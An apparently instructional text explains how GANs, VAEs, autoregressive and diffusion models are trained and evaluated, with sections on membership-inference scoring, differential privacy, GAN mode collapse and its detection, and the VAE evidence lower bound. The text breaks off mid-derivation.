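# How GANs, VAEs, autoregressive models and diffusion models work, and where each can be attacked

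## What generative models do and how attacks on them are measured

A generative model is a computer program that learns from examples, such as photographs or sentences, and then produces new ones that resemble them. Most of the models in use follow one of four designs: generative adversarial networks (GANs), variational autoencoders (VAEs), autoregressive models and diffusion models. All four are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights from the examples, and the weights can hold more information about those examples than the developer meant to release. Anyone who can tamper with the examples can also change how the model behaves. Attackers exploit both weaknesses, and auditors run the same attacks to measure how vulnerable a model is.

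### Learning a distribution and sampling from it

To a computer, a colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels is a list of 196,608 numbers, three for each pixel. Almost all such lists look like static rather than photographs. The data distribution, $p_{\text{data}}$, gives high values to the plausible lists and low values to the rest. Lu (2026), a textbook on generative modelling, uses the example of horse pictures, where no single picture is the best one, so generating a horse means drawing at random from the range of plausible horses. Nobody can write $p_{\text{data}}$ down, so the developer fits a model distribution $p_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, to a finite set of examples drawn from it. Sampling means drawing a new item $x$ from $p_\theta$. When the user supplies a prompt or label $y$, the draw comes from $p_\theta(x \mid y)$ instead.

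Suppose we fit a model to ten days of weather, seven dry and three wet. The model has one weight $\theta$, the probability that a day is dry. The *likelihood* is the probability that the model gives to the data, here $\theta^7(1-\theta)^3$, and it is highest at $\theta = 0.7$. In practice, developers work with a *loss*, a number that training reduces. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the likelihood, averaged over the examples. In this case it is 0.693 at $\theta = 0.5$ and 0.611 at the optimum.

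*Gradient descent* finds the optimum without trying every value. It computes the slope of the loss and takes a small step downhill:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\text{loss}$$

With a step size $\eta$ of 0.1, the toy model moves from 0.5 to 0.58, then to 0.63, and continues towards 0.7. Training a large network applies the same rule to billions of weights at once, using a random batch of examples at each step.

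The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far one distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log p(x) - \log q(x)\right]$$

The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. In the weather example, the divergence from the data to the model at $\theta = 0.5$ is 0.082, which equals the gap between the two losses above. They match because the average negative log-likelihood is the KL divergence plus a constant that depends only on the data. Raising the likelihood is therefore the same as lowering the divergence.

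The KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. A model that predicts "always dry" has an infinite $\mathrm{KL}(\text{data}\,\|\,\text{model})$, because it gives zero probability to wet days that do occur, while $\mathrm{KL}(\text{model}\,\|\,\text{data})$ is only 0.36. Likelihood training therefore penalizes a model severely for leaving out part of the data. For the bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions that VAEs use, the divergence from a standard Gaussian has a simple closed form. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) gives it as $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - \log\sigma_i^2 - 1)$, where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and spread of each number in the code.

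Training lowers a model's loss more on the training examples than on other data from the same source. This creates a privacy risk, because a record with an unusually low loss may have been in the training set. Many membership attacks start from this difference in loss.

### The four designs

A GAN trains a generator to fool a second network, the discriminator, which tells real data from generated data. The generator turns random numbers into an image in one pass, but training is unstable and can end in mode collapse, where the generator produces only a few of the kinds of data in the training set.

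A VAE trains an encoder, which maps data to a distribution over short codes, and a decoder, which maps codes back to data. It also generates each sample in one pass, and the codes are useful for compression or editing, but the images tend to be blurry.

An autoregressive model generates data one token at a time, conditioning each token (such as a word fragment or a coded image patch) on the tokens before it. Multiplying the conditional probabilities gives the exact likelihood of any sequence, $p(x) = \prod_t p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$. Generating a sequence takes one network pass per token.

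A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data, and generates by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps. Training is stable and the results are varied and sharp, but each image takes tens to hundreds of network passes, according to Tselepi, Sestito and colleagues (2026) in *Vision-centric generative AI models*.

The designs also differ in whether they provide a likelihood, which affects how they can be attacked. An autoregressive model gives an exact likelihood, VAEs and diffusion models give a bound on it, and a GAN gives only samples. An attacker can compute a loss for a particular record from an autoregressive model's token probabilities or from a diffusion model's error in removing noise. For a GAN, the closest substitute is the discriminator's output, but developers do not need to release the discriminator.

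For image quality the usual yardstick is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). Researchers run real and generated images through Inception, an image-recognition network, and summarise the internal features of each set by a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The score is the distance between the two summaries (r for real, g for generated):

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

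A lower FID is better. On 256-by-256 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, Tselepi and colleagues list an FID of 2.32 for a GAN with 166 million weights and 3.48 for an autoregressive model of similar size. FID combines quality and variety into one number and does not detect copying. A model that reproduced its training images exactly would score almost perfectly, so a good FID is not evidence of privacy.

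### Which designs current systems use

Text generation is still mostly autoregressive. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, classify the GPT, Gemini and Claude series as autoregressive, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) says the same of most deployed language models. The second paper adds that diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens in parallel, now serve production workloads. Diffusion models are attractive for their speed. *Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that an autoregressive model's delay grows in proportion to the length of the text, because the model must generate each token before starting the next.

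Diffusion and its close relative *flow matching* are the default methods for generating images and video. Flow matching trains a network to turn noise into data along a smooth, often straight path. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model*, call these two methods the dominant approaches in generative modelling. Recent image and video models increasingly use flow matching because it trains faster, according to *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (2026). For video, *Video Generation Models as World Models* (2026) lists autoregressive models behind diffusion and flow matching.

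Most of these systems combine more than one design. The usual arrangement is *latent diffusion*, in which a VAE compresses the image or clip and the diffusion model works on the compressed version. This takes far less computation than denoising pixels. *AttentionBender* (2026) describes this arrangement as typical of current video systems. Qwen-Image-2.0, an image model documented in May by Qwen (2026), the AI team of the Chinese company Alibaba, has three parts. A vision-language model converts the prompt into features, a VAE shrinks the image sixteenfold along each side, and a diffusion network does the denoising.

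In another kind of hybrid, an autoregressive model generates a plan in tokens and a diffusion model renders it. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) calls this a prominent frontier direction. The survey also finds that GANs are no longer at the frontier but are still used in industry where the speed of generating in a single pass matters. So an assessor of a current image generator will usually have a VAE and a diffusion model to test, and often a language model as well.

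### What an attacker may want, and with what access

Padariya, Taherkhani and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Generative Models*, reviewed more than a hundred papers on GANs and VAEs, and their categories serve for the other designs too. Much of that literature concerns attackers who want to learn about the training data:

- Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in the training data. If a hospital trained its model only on cancer patients, a correct "yes" is a diagnosis.
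- Dataset inference pools weak evidence from many records to decide whether a whole set was in the training data, which suits a regulator, or a photographer with a large portfolio.
- Attribute inference fills in a missing field, such as a test result, for someone whose other details the attacker already has.
- Extraction recovers training examples themselves.

Other attackers want to copy the model itself. A competitor who collects enough outputs can train a substitute that imitates the original without paying for the original data. Researchers call this "model extraction", a confusing name because the attack has little to do with extracting training examples.

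An attacker may also want to change what the model produces. Poisoning does this by altering the training data. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, and poisoning is one way to plant it. Other attacks alter the inputs when the model is in use, without changing its weights.

How much of this an attacker can do depends on their access to the model. With *black-box* access, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. Padariya and colleagues split this level in two. In the full black-box case, the attacker has only generated samples. In the partial case, the attacker also has some of the real training data or the latent codes, which are the vectors of numbers from which the model produces its outputs. With *white-box* access, the attacker also has the model's weights and internal values. A developer who publishes a model's weights permanently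 gives everyone white-box access.

Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) note in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* that black-box attacks on classifiers, the models that assign labels, do nearly as well as white-box attacks, because the loss is the strongest single clue to membership and an attacker can work it out from the classifier's output. An image service returns a picture, with no score for the record the attacker cares about, so there is less reason to expect black-box and white-box results to agree for generators. A claim that a model "resists membership inference" therefore means little unless it specifies the access level.

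### Scoring a membership attack

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien et al., 2021) describes the standard test as a game. A challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same source. The attacker computes a score for the record and answers "member" if the score passes a threshold.

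The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack correctly identifies, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members. A looser threshold raises both, so a TPR is only meaningful at a stated FPR. To measure the TPR at 1% FPR, the tester sets the threshold at the score that only 1% of known non-members exceed, then calculates the share of members above it. Random guessing would give a TPR of 1% at this FPR.

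Older papers reported plain accuracy, which doesn't show whether an attack can reliably identify anyone. Carlini and colleagues imagine one attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random on the rest, and another that has a 50.05% chance of being right about any person. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first endangers anyone. In a real test against an image classifier, an attack that called every low-loss image a member was 60% accurate overall, but only 48% accurate on the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it was most confident.

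A low loss doesn't prove that a model trained on a record, because some records are easy to model. A photograph of clear blue sky gets a low loss whether or not it was in the training data. Attackers can correct for this with *shadow models*, which are copies of the target's design trained on similar data, some with the record in question and some without. The record's losses under these models give two bell curves, one for "in" and one for "out", and the attacker checks which better explains its loss under the real target. Carlini and colleagues named their version the Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA. Jebreel and Sánchez used 256 shadow models for each of their tests, with each record included in the training data for half of them. That is affordable for small classifiers, but few outsiders could pay for 256 training runs of a large text-to-image model.

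### Why the base rate matters

Even a correct TPR and FPR do not say how far to trust a single accusation. That depends on the *base rate* $\pi$, the share of candidates who really are members. The precision, meaning the share of accusations that are right, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

Take a test with 70% TPR at 1% FPR, which would be a strong result.

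| Share of candidates who are members | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 88.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 41.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.5% |

In the last row, 100 of every 100,000 candidates are members. The test correctly flags 70 of them, but it also flags 999 of the 99,900 non-members, so only 70 of the 1,069 flagged candidates are members. Bringing precision back to 99% at that base rate would require an FPR of about 7 in a million, and measuring a rate that low would require well over a hundred thousand known non-members.

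Benchmarks usually make half the candidates members, a proportion that is rare in practice. An outsider also has to set thresholds on shadow models, and these may not transfer to the target. Jebreel and Sánchez tried this on image classifiers trained with ordinary precautions against overfitting, the tendency to fit the training examples too closely. LiRA's average precision was 91% when one candidate in ten was a member and 67% when one in a hundred was, with wide variation between target models. Published TPRs are best read as a measure of leakage. A separate calculation is needed to judge whether they would support a claim that a particular model was trained on a particular record.

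### Differential privacy

All these tests share a weakness: a failed attack may only mean that a better one exists. Differential privacy replaces the search for attacks with a mathematical limit on how much one training record can change the trained model. In the form that Sebag, Franceschi and colleagues (2025), in *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models*, state, a randomised training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible results,

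$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. Developers usually obtain the guarantee by changing gradient descent so that each step caps each record's influence, then adds random noise before updating the weights.

To apply the definition to the membership game, let $S$ be the set of trained models for which an attack would answer "member". The inequality then becomes $\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\text{FPR} + \delta$, and it holds for every attack, including those not yet invented. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, no attack can exceed 2.7% TPR at 1% FPR. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the bound at that FPR is far above 100%, so it rules out nothing. A model with $\varepsilon = 8$ may still leak little in practice, but only testing can show this. Sebag and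 colleagues found that GANs and diffusion models with the same $\varepsilon$ leak different amounts. The noise also reduces quality, so many developers forgo the guarantee or accept a large $\varepsilon$.

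## Training a GAN and checking it for mode collapse

A GAN provides no likelihood, so its developer cannot tell from the loss whether the model covers all of its training data. Mode collapse, the best-known failure of GANs, can therefore go unnoticed. It results from the way GANs learn.

### The objective and the training loop

The generator $G$ turns a latent code $z$, drawn at random from a simple distribution such as a Gaussian, into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image is real. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method and compared the two networks to counterfeiters and police. Both networks train on the same quantity, which the discriminator raises and the generator lowers:

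$$\min_G\max_D V, \qquad V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\log D(x)\big]$$

The discriminator raises $V$ by scoring real images near 1 and generated ones near 0. The generator lowers it by producing images that get high scores. Training alternates between the two:

1. Draw a batch of real images and a batch of codes, and run the codes through the generator.
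2. Move the discriminator's weights one gradient step up $V$, leaving the generator alone. Some developers repeat this several times per round, but Goodfellow and colleagues did it once, the cheapest option.
3. Draw new codes and move the generator's weights one step down $V$, leaving the discriminator alone.

In step 3 the gradient passes back through the discriminator. The generator therefore learns from the slope of $D$ at the images it has just made, and real images affect it only through the discriminator. After training, the developer can discard the discriminator and sample an image by drawing one code and running the generator once.

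### Why the objective works in theory

Fix the generator and consider a single image $x$. It contributes $p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_g(x)\log(1-D(x))$ to $V$, where $p_g$ is the distribution of generated images. Setting the derivative with respect to $D(x)$ to zero gives $p_{\text{data}}(x)/D(x) = p_g(x)/(1-D(x))$, so the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}$$

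Now put $D^*$ back into $V$. Let $m = \frac{1}{2}(p_{\text{data}}+p_g)$ be the average of the two distributions. Then $D^* = \frac{1}{2}\,p_{\text{data}}/m$ and $1-D^* = \frac{1}{2}\,p_g/m$. Each of the two terms in $V$ becomes a KL divergence minus $\log 2$:

$$V(D^*,G) = -\log 4 + \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,m) + \mathrm{KL}(p_g\,\|\,m) = -\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_g)$$

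The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is the average of those two KL divergences. It is zero only when the distributions are identical, so the generator does best by matching the data exactly. The discriminator then outputs ½ everywhere, and $V$ is $-\log 4$, about −1.386.

Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training reaches this optimum, but only for the case where the discriminator is optimal at every step and each update changes $p_g$ directly. In practice, training updates the networks' weights instead. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the game is then nonconvex for the generator and nonconcave for the discriminator, and the classical convergence guarantees do not apply.

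### How a generator gets stuck

Suppose half the data are of kind A and half of kind B, and the generator makes only A. The best discriminator scores A at 0.5/(0.5 + 1) = 1/3 and B at 1. $V$ is then about −0.955, well above the ideal −1.386, so the objective does penalize the generator for omitting B.

The generator still gets no signal towards B, because all its samples lie in A, where the discriminator's score is a constant 1/3 and has no slope to follow. The high score on B would help only if some samples landed near B. The convergence proof avoids this problem because it allows an update to raise $p_g$ at B directly, whereas a real update can only move the samples that the generator already makes. If a large step carries every sample to B, the scores swap to 1/3 on B and 1 on A, and the generator may alternate between A and B without ever producing both at once.

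Goodfellow and colleagues called mode collapse "the Helvetica scenario" in the original GAN paper, and warned against training the generator too long without updating the discriminator.

### Repairing the loss

The earliest fix dealt with weak gradients. Early in training, generated images are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, and $\log(1-D(G(z)))$ hardly changes when the images improve. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore trained the generator to minimise $-\log D(G(z))$ instead, now called the *non-saturating loss*. If $D(G(z))$ is 0.01, the slope with respect to the discriminator's raw score (before it is converted to a probability) has magnitude 0.01 under the original loss and 0.99 under the new one.

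Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, showed why the problem persists beyond the early steps. Real images fill only a thin surface within the space of possible pixel values. Generated images do too, because each is made from a code with far fewer numbers than the image. Two thin surfaces hardly ever overlap, so a perfect discriminator exists, and its output is constant on each surface. To test this, they froze the generator of DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, at three stages of training and trained a new discriminator against it each time. The new discriminator sometimes reached full accuracy in under 50 steps, even when the samples looked good. Under the original loss, the generator's gradient then shrank by orders of magnitude. Under the non-saturating loss, it grew large and noisy, and the resulting updates made the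 images worse.

They also proved that, with an optimal discriminator, the non-saturating loss has the same gradient as $\mathrm{KL}(p_g\,\|\,p_{\text{data}}) - 2\,\mathrm{JSD}$. This KL divergence runs from model to data, so it stays small when the model leaves out part of the data (only 0.69 in the A and B example). The non-saturating loss therefore speeds up learning but does little to make the generator cover all the data.

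Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, replaced the divergence with the *earth-mover* or Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to move one distribution's probability onto the other, counted as mass times distance. Their example has real data on a vertical line and generated data on a parallel line at distance $\theta$. The JSD is $\log 2$ for every $\theta$ except zero, so it doesn't show whether the lines are getting closer. The earth-mover distance is $|\theta|$, which falls steadily as they approach. To estimate it, a network called the *critic* replaces the discriminator and outputs an unbounded score $f(x)$:

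$$W = \max_{f}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_z[f(G(z))], \quad\text{where the slope of } f \text{ never exceeds } 1$$

Limiting the critic's slope helps with mode collapse. Suppose the real data is split evenly between points A and B, a distance $d$ apart, and every generated sample is at A. The best critic rises steadily from A to B, which gives the generated samples a direction to follow. The Wasserstein distance between the real and generated distributions falls from $d/2$ to zero if half the samples move to B, but stays at $d/2$ if they all move toward B together, so the generator still has to learn to send different codes to different places.

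Arjovsky and colleagues trained three generator designs on photographs of bedrooms and saw no mode collapse, but they judged this by looking at samples. A more solid benefit was that the critic's loss fell as the images improved, which gave developers a usable measure of progress. The method's weak point was that it limited the critic's slope by clipping every weight to a small range, which they called "a clearly terrible way" to do it.

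### Gradient penalties

Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, found that clipping drives weights to the two ends of the allowed range and leaves the critic able to represent only very simple functions. In a 12-layer critic, gradients also exploded or vanished at each of the clipping ranges they tried. Their alternative, WGAN-GP, adds a penalty to the critic's loss:

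$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\left[(\|\nabla_{\hat{x}} D(\hat{x})\| - 1)^2\right]$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is a random point on the straight line between a real image and a generated one, and $\lambda$ is 10. The team trained 200 randomly chosen network designs on small ImageNet pictures. WGAN-GP reached an Inception score (an older quality measure, where higher is better) above 5 with 189 designs, and the standard GAN did so with 42. WGAN-GP scored above 7 with 109 designs, and the standard GAN with 6. The team chose the range of designs to show a regime where the method works, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere.

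WGAN-GP also has a theoretical flaw. Once the generator matches the data, the discriminator should be flat, so that no gradient pushes the generator away again, but WGAN-GP's penalty pulls the slope towards 1. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) analysed a simple example exactly and showed that, even starting near the solution, training with WGAN-GP does not always converge, while training with a penalty that pulls the slope towards zero does. The usual zero-centred penalty, which Shirvani also describes, is called $R_1$ and is proportional to the average of $\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2$ over real images. $R_2$ is the same penalty on generated images.

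### R3GAN

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, combined both penalties with a *relativistic paired loss*, which scores each generated image against a real one:

$$\min_G\max_D\ \mathbb{E}_{x,z}\left[\log\sigma\big(D(x) - D(G(z))\big)\right]$$

$D$ is again an unbounded score, and $\sigma$ squashes the difference into a probability. Under the classic loss, a single boundary can separate all real images from all generated ones, so the generator only needs to move each sample just past it, wherever that is easiest. Pairing places a boundary near each real image. Earlier work cited by Huang and colleagues proved that the paired loss has no local minima in which the generator has dropped modes. This doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find the right solution, and Huang and colleagues proved that without a penalty it sometimes won't.

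The paired loss was tested on Stacked MNIST, in which each image combines three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 equally common modes that a digit classifier can count. With only $R_1$, training diverged early under both the classic and the paired loss. With $R_1$ and $R_2$, training was stable under both, and the generator produced 693 modes with the classic loss and all 1,000 with the paired loss. Only the loss differed between those two runs, so this is good evidence that pairing reduces mode dropping, at least on simple images.

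The finished system, R3GAN, pairs the loss with a modern network. It also covered all 1,000 modes, compared with 99 for DCGAN, 940 for StyleGAN2 and 959 for WGAN-GP. Five other models in the comparison reached 1,000, so the count no longer separates the best models.

R3GAN's image quality is competitive with that of the diffusion models Huang and colleagues chose for comparison, all from 2023 or earlier. FFHQ contains face photographs, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes. The last column gives recall, a measure of variety explained below, where higher is better.

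| Dataset | R3GAN's FID, in one pass | Best multi-step diffusion FID (passes) | R3GAN's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ, 256×256 | 2.75 | 4.98 (200) | 0.49 |
| FFHQ, 64×64 | 1.95 | 2.39 (79) | 0.53 |
| CIFAR-10, 32×32 | 1.96 | 2.48 (35) | 0.57 |
| ImageNet, 32×32 | 1.27 | 2.87 (1,000) | 0.63 |
| ImageNet, 64×64 | 2.09 | 2.23 (79) | 0.59 |

Most of the improvement in FID came from modernising the network. In shorter test runs on FFHQ, a StyleGAN2 stripped of its special features scored 12.46. The new loss lowered this to 11.65, and the network changes lowered it to 7.05. The loss mattered because it kept training stable enough for the team to change the network. The team had not tested R3GAN on high-resolution ImageNet or large-scale text-to-image generation, so these results do not show that GANs have caught up with current image generators.

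### Detecting collapse

When the modes are known, counting them is the clearest test for mode collapse. The tester generates many samples, classifies them and counts the classes that appear. But this count misses repetition within a mode, which *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026) calls *intra-mode collapse*. In this case, the generator reaches every mode but maps many different codes to almost the same image. For example, a generator that produced the same "7" for every code in the "7" region would still be counted as covering that mode.

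Computing recall requires no labels. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) uses a pretrained network to turn all images into feature vectors. The tester then draws a sphere around each generated image's vector, reaching to its $k$-th nearest generated neighbour. Recall is the share of real images whose vectors fall inside at least one sphere. Swapping the roles of real and generated images gives *precision*, which measures realism (not the precision of a membership test). A larger $k$ raises both scores, so recall scores are comparable only at the same $k$.

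Recall detects losses of variety that FID misses. On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues report that StyleGAN-XL had a slightly better FID than R3GAN (1.85 against 1.96) but a clearly worse recall (0.47 against 0.57). On ImageNet at 64×64 pixels, R3GAN had a better FID than the diffusion models in their table, but its recall was slightly below the roughly 0.63 that many diffusion models reach.

The standard test of a recall metric is to reduce a generator's variety by pulling its latent codes towards their average, then see whether the score falls. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) repeated this experiment on StyleGAN, and its tests on artificial data found that precision and recall are hard to estimate in high dimensions. In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) ran six pairs of realism and variety metrics through simple artificial tests,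 including one that removes nine of ten modes, and every metric failed many of them. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) proposes replacement metrics and reran the same benchmark with the original code. Seven pass-or-fail results changed because the random seeds differed between runs. A recall score is therefore useful for comparing models under identical settings, but a value such as 0.6 does not show on its own that a model is varied enough.

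A more concrete test is to look for near-duplicates among the generated images. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) bases its test on the birthday paradox, the fact that 23 people are enough for an even chance of a shared birthday. If a generator had $N$ equally likely images, a batch of $s$ samples would contain a repeat with probability of about $1-e^{-s^2/2N}$. The tester generates a batch, uses a program to find the 20 most similar pairs, checks them by eye for near-duplicates, and repeats with new batches.

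For DCGAN trained on celebrity faces, batches of about 400 contained a duplicate at least half the time. By the formula, that implies roughly 115,000 distinct faces, fewer than the 200,000 or so training images. ALI, a GAN that also learns to map images back to codes, needed batches of about 1,000 to reach the same rate. For a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, the batch size needed varied widely between classes, which a single overall score would have hidden. Batches of 50 were enough for cars and frogs, while aeroplanes and ships took 500.

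The test can mislead if the generator produces one image very often but varied images otherwise, though that repetition is also a fault. It also works poorly on blurry images, and Arora and Zhang could not get a clear answer for VAEs. An auditor should also run it on an equal number of real images, since real datasets contain near-duplicates too.

### Is mode collapse a security weakness?

Collapse could help an attacker, or harm the people in the data, in three ways, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

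One risk of mode collapse is that outputs become predictable. Suppose a website uses generated faces to test whether visitors are human, and its generator can produce 115,000 equally likely faces. An attacker who collected 115,000 samples would have a near-copy of about 63% of future test images. Arora and Zhang measured the repetition that would make this possible but did not test an attack that exploits it.

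Synthetic data may also leave out minority cases, because the objective barely penalizes the generator for omitting them. If a group makes up 1% of the data and the generator drops it entirely, the best discriminator scores the generated images at 0.497, compared with 0.5 for a perfect generator. Overall recall would fall by about one percentage point at most. A diagnostic model trained on such data could fail on patients from the missing group, so recall should be calculated for each group separately. R3GAN's classic-loss baseline missed 307 modes, which measures omission directly, but every mode in that test was equally common, so it doesn't show whether rare modes are dropped more often.

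GANs can also help with rare cases when developers check for them. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Scarcity*, trained R3GAN on about 3,600 images of human embryos, in which the brief three-cell stage is rare. Adding generated images to balance the classes raised a classifier's recall for that stage (the share of three-cell images it identified) from 0.06 to 0.69, without harming the other classes. With settings close to those used for large datasets, the FID had been about 259, and it took many adjustments to lower it to 36. The experiment didn't measure how often GANs leave out a rare class.

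Arora and Zhang directly tested the third concern, that a collapsed generator reproduces its training records, by looking for the training images nearest to the duplicates they had found. On CIFAR-10, the nearest images were quite different from the duplicates, and the DCGAN faces were not simply copies either. They concluded that the fault was a lack of variety rather than memorisation. This is evidence against treating collapse as a sign of leakage, but it rests on visual comparison of a few images from 2017 models. The test also did not cover the discriminator, whose scores can reveal which records were in the training set if it memorises them, as Pan and colleagues suspect theirs did early in training. Auditors should therefore test for collapse and copying separately.

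### Current uses of adversarial losses

Adversarial losses now also help speed up diffusion models. *GAS* (Oganov, Bykov and colleagues, 2025) starts with a trained diffusion model and a slow, accurate sampling procedure, the "teacher". It then trains a "student" procedure that runs the same network only a few times. The student learns when to run the network and how to weight its earlier results at each step. This leaves few parameters to train, so the method takes much less compute than training a new fast model.

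The main loss compares the student's image with the teacher's. The student has too few adjustable numbers to copy the teacher exactly, so its images lose fine detail. Oganov and colleagues therefore add R3GAN's paired loss and gradient penalties, and report fewer artefacts and better detail. They chose the paired loss because it discourages mode dropping. A developer who replaces a slow sampler with one trained this way should still compare the recall and near-duplicate rate of the two, because sharper images can still lack variety.

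## Training a variational autoencoder and sampling from it

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE). Unlike a GAN, a VAE learns by maximizing a lower bound on the likelihood of its training data.

### Why nobody can compute the likelihood directly

A VAE treats each image as the product of two random steps. A short code $z$ comes from a fixed distribution called the *prior*, $p(z)$, usually a standard Gaussian in which every number has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A decoder network with weights $\theta$ then turns the code into a distribution over images, $p_\theta(x \mid z)$. Any code might have produced a given image, so the image's probability adds up the contributions of all of them:

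$$p_\theta(x) = \int p(z)\,p_\theta(x \mid z)\,dz$$

This integral has no closed-form solution because it contains a neural network. Estimating it by averaging over random codes doesn't work either, because almost every code decodes to a different image and contributes practically nothing to the average. If a code had 30 numbers and each had to fall in the right tenth of its range, only one draw in $10^{30}$ would succeed.

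It would help to know which codes could have produced the image. The distribution of codes given the image is the *posterior*, $p_\theta(z \mid x) = p(z)\,p_\theta(x \mid z)/p_\theta(x)$, but computing it requires the same unknown $p_\theta(x)$. Kingma and Welling therefore trained a second network, the encoder, to approximate it. For each image, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for every number in the code. These define a Gaussian, $q_\phi(z \mid x)$, where $\phi$ stands for the encoder's weights.

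### The evidence lower bound

The posterior formula rearranges to $p_\theta(x) = p(z)\,p_\theta(x \mid z)/p_\theta(z \mid x)$, which holds for every code. Take logarithms, add and subtract $\log q_\phi(z \mid x)$, and average over codes drawn from the encoder's distribution:

$$\log p_\theta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p_\theta(x \mid z)] - \mathrm{KL}(q_\phi(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)) + \mathrm{KL}(q_\phi(z \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(z \mid x))$$

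The last divergence involves the unknown posterior, but it can't be negative. Dropping it leaves the *evidence lower bound*, or ELBO:

$$\text{ELBO} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p_\theta(x \mid z)]}_{\text{reconstruction term}} - \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(q_\phi(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z))}_{\text{KL term}}$$

The reconstruction term is high when codes drawn for an image decode back to that image. The KL term charges the encoder for moving its code distribution away from the prior. Suppose the encoder gives one number in the code a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The formula for Gaussians gives

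$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1^2 + 0.5^2 - \ln 0.5^2 - 1\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0.25 + 1.386 - 1) \approx 0.82 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the natural-logarithm unit of information, about 1.44 bits. Shifting the mean accounts for 0.50 of the 0.82 nats, and narrowing the spread accounts for the other 0.32.

The gap between the ELBO and the true log-likelihood can be computed exactly in a toy model. The "image" is a single number, $x = 2$, and the decoder outputs the code plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. With the code distribution above, the reconstruction term is −1.54, so the ELBO is −2.36, while the true log-likelihood is −2.27. The gap of about 0.1 arises because the encoder's distribution has a standard deviation of 0.5, which is narrower than the true posterior's 0.71. A better encoder would close the gap without any change to the decoder, so a low ELBO can result from a poor encoder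 as well as from a poor decoder.

### Reparameterisation and the training step

Gradient descent needs to know how the bound changes when the encoder's weights change. The code is a random draw, though, and a draw has no slope. Kingma and Welling judged the usual workaround impractical because its gradient estimates vary too much. Their alternative, the *reparameterisation trick*, draws noise $\epsilon$ from a standard Gaussian and computes

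$$z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$$

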